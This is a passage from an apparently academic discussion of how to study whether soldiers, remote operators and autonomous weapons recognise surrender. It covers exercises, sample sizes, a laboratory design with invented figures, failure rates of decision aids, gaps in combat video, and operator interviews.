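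| Engagement logs and video | Share of attacks in which a protected person was visible while someone could still stop | Attacks that a pilot steered to the end and attacks that software finished | The missing recordings are not a random sample |
| Interviews with operators | Reported refusals, overrides and changed settings | Crews of more and less automated systems, with their accounts checked against logs | Poor memory and fear of prosecution |

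Armies already train with lasers on rifles and sensors on uniforms that record hits. In an exercise with this equipment, role-players could drop their weapons, wave a cloth, lie still or crawl towards the soldiers, and some could keep fighting. Researchers would also have to count enemies who escape, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by never shooting.

An exercise like this could help with the disagreement between Sparrow and Wood over whether machines can recognise surrender. Wood's evidence in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* includes South Korean sentry guns, but in 2017 SIPRI knew of only one system with this ability, the SGR-A1. It could reportedly detect raised arms, but it was already out of service. Researchers could test newer software on video of the role-players without connecting the software to a weapon.

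The number of encounters needed is a serious obstacle. Participants will hesitate to shoot if they expect every enemy to surrender, so suppose that only one encounter in four includes a surrender. Researchers need about 60 surrenders in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in wrong shots from 30 to 10 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Three groups would therefore need 720 encounters, or 120 hours at ten minutes each. Detecting a fall from 10 to 5 percent would take about 430 surrenders per group and 860 hours in total. An exercise could reveal a large difference between soldiers and remote operators but would probably miss a small one.

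A controlled laboratory experiment could test directly whether close combat needs separate study. Participants would face either vehicles or people and have either two minutes or four seconds to decide. The figures below are invented.

| Share of wrong decisions | Two minutes | Four seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2% | 4% |
| People | 5% | ? |

Time pressure adds two percentage points to the error rate for vehicles, which doubles it. If time pressure also added two points for people, the missing figure would be 7 percent, and if it doubled the rate, the figure would be 10 percent. A result between 7 and 10 percent would suggest that researchers can study time pressure and human targets separately and combine what they learn. A result of 20 percent would mean that the two together create a difficulty that neither explains alone, which would be good evidence for a separate field.

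Adding an aid to the test shows whether soldiers notice its mistakes. The mistakes must be rare, or the soldiers will stop trusting the aid. If 50 soldiers each make 200 decisions with an aid that fails once in 100 decisions, they will encounter about 100 failures in total, enough to estimate the share they catch to within roughly ten percentage points. If the aid fails once in 1,000 decisions, they will encounter only about ten.

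Logs and video from combat show how people act when the fear and the enemy are real, but many recordings will be missing. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 drone attacks and has complete video of 600, and reviewers find that one person had surrendered before impact in each of 12 attacks. That is 2 percent of the recorded attacks, but the share across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1.2 percent, if none of the other 400 involved a surrender, to 41.2 percent, if all of them did. The true figure is very unlikely to be near the top of that range, but video often fails in the last seconds, when software may be steering and a surrender would matter most.

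Reviewers also have an advantage over the pilot because they can pause the video. They should first watch each attack once at normal speed, without knowing how it ended, and record whether they would have stopped the attack.

Ekelhof learned how targeting staffs work in practice by talking to them, and researchers could also interview drone pilots, squad leaders and the mechanics who change the software. These people may know things that logs don't record, such as why a crew switched off a warning that sounded too often. Researchers would have to promise anonymity, which would make the accounts harder for others to check. Soldiers who surrendered to a machine could explain whether they knew how to make themselves understood. Researchers should wait until these soldiers are released to ask, because a prisoner of war cannot freely refuse an interview.
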